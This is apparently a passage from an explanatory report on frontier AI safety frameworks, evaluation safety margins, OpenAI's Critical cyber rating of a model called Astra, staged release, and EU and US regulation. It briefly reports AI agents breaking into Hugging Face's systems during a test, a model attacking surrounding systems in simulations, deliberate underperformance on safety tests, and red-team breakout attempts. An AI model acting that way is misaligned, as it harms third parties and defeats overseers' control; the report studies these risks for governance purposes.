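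OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as killing or seriously injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place while still developing it.

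In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. One covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The other two cover AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of leading research teams.

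Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model may pose severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) says it uses early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas.

With thresholds like these, a developer doesn't have to predict every ability, but someone still has to think of each route to disaster, or it will be left out. OpenAI tracks an area only if it meets five criteria, which include a plausible route from the ability to the harm and a way to measure the ability. It puts some abilities that it can't yet measure well, such as deliberately doing badly in safety tests, on a separate list for research.

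A fixed set of tests has the same weakness. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks, and instead required an argument that each model was far enough below the thresholds. This reverses the ordinary burden of proof, because a lack of evidence that a model is safe becomes a reason to add safeguards. The coding assistant's risk table, by contrast, leaves a hazard out of its total when there is too little evidence for it.

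Developers may find that burden hard to meet as their models approach a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

The frameworks also differ in what they commit a company to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared policies from twelve developers and found that nine set out how often to test and eight gave conditions for halting their plans. Companies can change these conditions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Its current policy commits it to delay mainly when it has a significant lead, or when its competitors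 can show that they have strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This worry is reasonable, but under the new policy, detecting a dangerous ability no longer guarantees that development will stop.

### How large a safety margin should be

A developer can't test a model continuously during training. If the developer tests after every fourfold increase in compute, a model could be safely below the danger level at one test and above it before the next. The developer therefore needs a warning level, set below the danger level by at least as much as a model could gain between tests.

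The S-curve from the direct forecasts of test scores shows how large this gap has to be. Each tenfold increase in compute adds v to the number inside σ, so a fourfold increase adds v × log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6v. If a score of 50 per cent is dangerous, then

$$\text{warning score} = \sigma\big(0 - v\log_{10} 4\big)$$

because σ(0) is 50 per cent. The last column of this table allows for a sixfold increase in compute between tests.

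| Steepness of the curve (v) | Warning score for a fourfold increase | Warning score for a sixfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 17% |
| 4 | 8% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

With v = 2, a model that scores just under 23 per cent will score just under 50 per cent with four times as much training compute, so the developer can wait for the next test. If the model scores 25 per cent instead, the developer has to put safeguards in place before training continues.

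The bottom row shows the case where an ability appears abruptly. A model with a true success rate of 0.2 per cent has about a 55 per cent chance of getting nothing right on a test of 300 questions. The developer would then probably see no difference between a model that has reached the warning level and one with no ability. Repeated sampling or hints might help, but only if the developer has chosen the right task.

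A model can also improve between tests without more compute. Suppose that better post-training could add another 1.0 to the number inside σ, and that the testers' prompts might understate the model's ability by 0.5. With v = 2, the total allowance rises from 1.2 to 2.7, and the warning score falls from 23 to about 6 per cent. If the extra allowances turn out to be unnecessary, the developer will have paid for safeguards long before they were needed, because the model won't reach the danger level until it has had about 22 times as much compute as it had at the warning score.

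A safety margin depends on a forecast of how quickly scores can rise. If v is 4 but the developer assumes 2, the warning will come too late.

Anthropic tried to use such a margin. Its first policy referred to a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods. For example, three times the compute used three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase. Since the company planned to test after every fourfold increase, the buffer would have left a factor of 1.5 to spare. But when Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, because it could not predict a buffer with confidence using the techniques it had. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly, but expected that it might need quantitative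 predictions later.

The company then dropped the sixfold figure. It continued to require thorough tests after every fourfold increase, but let improvements from post-training accumulate for six months between tests instead of three. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. More thorough tests can reduce the allowance needed for error, but a longer interval increases the allowance needed for progress between tests. The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

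Real scores can rise faster than a moderate margin allows. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. If 76 per cent had been the danger level, then with v = 2 the warning level would have been 49 per cent for a fourfold increase and 40 per cent for a sixfold one. GPT-5 scored below both, so a developer who tested only these two models would have had no warning.

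### How OpenAI came to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical

In 2026 OpenAI became the first of these companies to report a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own framework.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its framework |
| December 2025 | It says it is planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity |
| February 2026 | It releases the first model that it treats as High |
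| August 7 | It says it cannot rule out that Astra, still unreleased, is Critical |
| September 1 | It declares Astra Critical |
| September 3 | It releases Astra with restrictions |

OpenAI's framework described Critical cyberattacks well over a year before the company had a model that could carry them out, so it had foreseen this kind of ability. Its forecast of the High level was also useful. According to Axios, OpenAI expected hacking scores to keep rising, and two months later it released a model that it treated as High. The forecast was vague about timing, but it was public and turned out to be right. It was also cautious enough to be hard to refute, because planning as though a model *could* reach a level doesn't commit a company to a probability.

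The Critical finding came from tests of the model itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes evaluations "over the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Under the framework, however, a model needs stronger safeguards as soon as it becomes Critical, even during development. A test can detect this only after it has happened, so some work on Astra must have gone on without the controls that OpenAI later thought necessary.

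In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18, 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work. The guideline for a Critical model was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. By August 18, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This was less than a complete halt, although OpenAI had not yet declared Astra Critical.

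The evidence for the final rating is fairly strong, but it comes from OpenAI. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

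Astra found the two unreported flaws even though the test only required it to exploit flaws that the test's designers had chosen. Testers who look for one ability can sometimes discover a related one by accident, particularly if they read what the model did as well as recording its score.

This case suggests that developers can foresee a broad area of danger years ahead but have only weeks of warning before a specific model reaches a given level of ability. It is less informative about abilities that nobody has listed as risks, because almost everyone has listed cyberattack.

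### Whether staged release can replace forecasting

If forecasts are unreliable, a developer might do better without them. It could test a new model in isolation, let employees use it, give it to a small group of customers, and widen access only if nothing goes wrong. Monitoring at each stage would reveal unexpected abilities, including those no forecaster would have thought of.

There is a good case for this. Anderljung and colleagues observe that releasing models gradually has been one of the main ways to find out what they can do. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers have to deploy a model to a million people before they discover some of its abilities. Users try far more inputs than any test team. Astra also offers some support, because OpenAI discovered its abilities before releasing it and was able to restrict access to the most dangerous ones.

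OpenAI has since formalised the approach. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model passes through research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before each move. At the research stage, the company can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment.

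OpenAI made many of these changes because the first stage had failed. In July 2026, agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during testing, before the stages of release that were supposed to limit the harm. OpenAI reported that in a later simulation of the test environment, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. A developer therefore needs some idea of what a model might be able to do before building the environment for its first test.

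Monitoring also takes time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that the alert was a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Although an hour is quick for a human investigation, it is a long time for an agent that can run thousands of commands. The monitoring also uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers, so a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to do less of it.

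The approach is weakest when a developer can't reverse a step. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall published or stolen parameters. Some harmful behaviour is also so rare that a small group of early users wouldn't encounter it, as the estimates of rare behaviour show.

Safeguards also take longer to build than tests take to run. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards required substantial engineering work, at great cost and delay to its research. Even a rough forecast lets a company start that work early. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to begin on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has.

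Staged release is a good way to find abilities that nobody predicted, provided that the first stages are secure and the developer can reverse the release. Developers still need to forecast dangers that would cause harm in the first stage.

### Intended purpose in European and American law

Product law has traditionally focused on what a product is for, which avoids the question of what it might be able to do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes this approach to AI systems. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as shown by the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act treats certain purposes, such as choosing between job applicants, as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must consider the risks of the system's intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

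Suppose a company sells an assistant for summarising meetings, and a customer starts using it to rank job applicants. The customer has changed the purpose to a high-risk one, so under the Act it takes on the provider's duties. This applies even if nobody knew that the assistant could rank people. Because responsibility depends on what someone decided to do with the system, the regulator doesn't need a complete list of its abilities.

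The approach is less useful when an ability causes harm even though nobody has chosen a new purpose for the system, as when an agent breaks into a server while trying to complete an ordinary task. The concept of "reasonably foreseeable" misuse doesn't help much either, because nobody foresaw the harm.

It also doesn't fit the model inside the assistant, which has no single purpose. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, defined as models that show "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The definition is based on breadth of ability and doesn't require emergence, which Uuk and colleagues proposed as one of four possible tests. A company can thus limit its product to one purpose while the model inside it is still legally general-purpose.

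Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, the Act, as adopted, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold.

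A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before training has finished. The provider may argue that its model is an exception to the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model that used less compute as posing such a risk.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Companies that follow it define risk levels and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest level they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their assumptions and main uncertainties. They must also allow a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for tests that understate what a model can do.

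The Code is unusual among legal documents because it calls for forecasts of AI abilities. If companies published their estimates, outsiders could check them, as they did with Marin's loss forecast. But the estimates concern when a model will reach a level that someone has already described. For abilities that no one has described, the Code calls on companies to look for other possible systemic risks beyond the four it names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

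The legal list can differ from a company's own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dropped persuasion in 2025, tracks three areas, and neither manipulation nor loss of control is among them. Both have sections in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Having several lists written by different people makes it less likely that they all omit the same risk.

GovAI notes that the developers' frameworks in turn served as a foundation for the EU Act and two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. This gave legislators a tested starting point, but it also means that a danger missing from the frameworks could easily be missing from the law.

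American rules for medical devices rely on "intended use", which resembles the European idea of intended purpose. The Food and Drug Administration looks for the objective intent of those responsible for a product, as shown by its labelling, advertising, design and distribution. Software sold for diagnosing heart disease is normally a device, while a chatbot sold for general conversation normally is not, even if it can make the same diagnosis.

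Weissman and colleagues showed the gap this leaves when GPT-4 gave device-like advice in every emergency they tried, despite an instruction not to. A disclaimer is evidence of what the company intends, but it doesn't control what the model does. Regulators could partly close the gap by treating a company as intending any use it knows is common, but this would make the company responsible for a very large number of uses, many of them harmless. This rule would also not cover an ability that neither the company nor its users had discovered.

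### The case for and against compute thresholds

The European presumption and California's SB 53 both use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. California's threshold is higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned the same figure in 2023, as an amount that perhaps no model had yet used. They suggested compute as an initial way to identify models that might advance the state of the art, and expected regulators to refine it later.

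Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend this use in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Compute correlates with a model's abilities and risks, outsiders can verify it, and a developer knows it early. No test score has all these advantages, since a score exists only after training and depends on the prompt. Heim and Koessler would use a threshold as a first filter to decide which models to inspect more closely, but they would not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

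In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that anyone who relies on a fixed threshold overestimates our ability to predict which abilities emerge at which scale. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and developers can improve a model in ways that add little to its training compute.

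The forecasting evidence supports parts of both arguments. Compute predicts loss well within a single training recipe, so a regulator can use it to learn something about a model before training. But it predicts particular abilities badly, and the relationship between compute and ability changes over time. Zhang and colleagues found that the best scores on hard mathematics kept rising for models with the same pretraining compute, probably because of better post-training. A compute threshold that covered every model with a given mathematical ability in 2024 would have missed some in 2026.

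This matters less for a filter than for a final judgement. If a regulator sets the line too low, the main result is unnecessary inspections of some harmless models, but if it sets the line too high, a dangerous model may not be inspected at all. The power to designate models below the line reduces the second problem, but only once someone has noticed what the model can do.

A threshold could also count compute used after pretraining, as SB 53 does by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total. This makes it harder to stay below the threshold by moving work from pretraining to post-training. It would still miss improvements that involve no training. For example, Astra's score rose by 37 points without further training when ARC Prize moved it to a different test harness.
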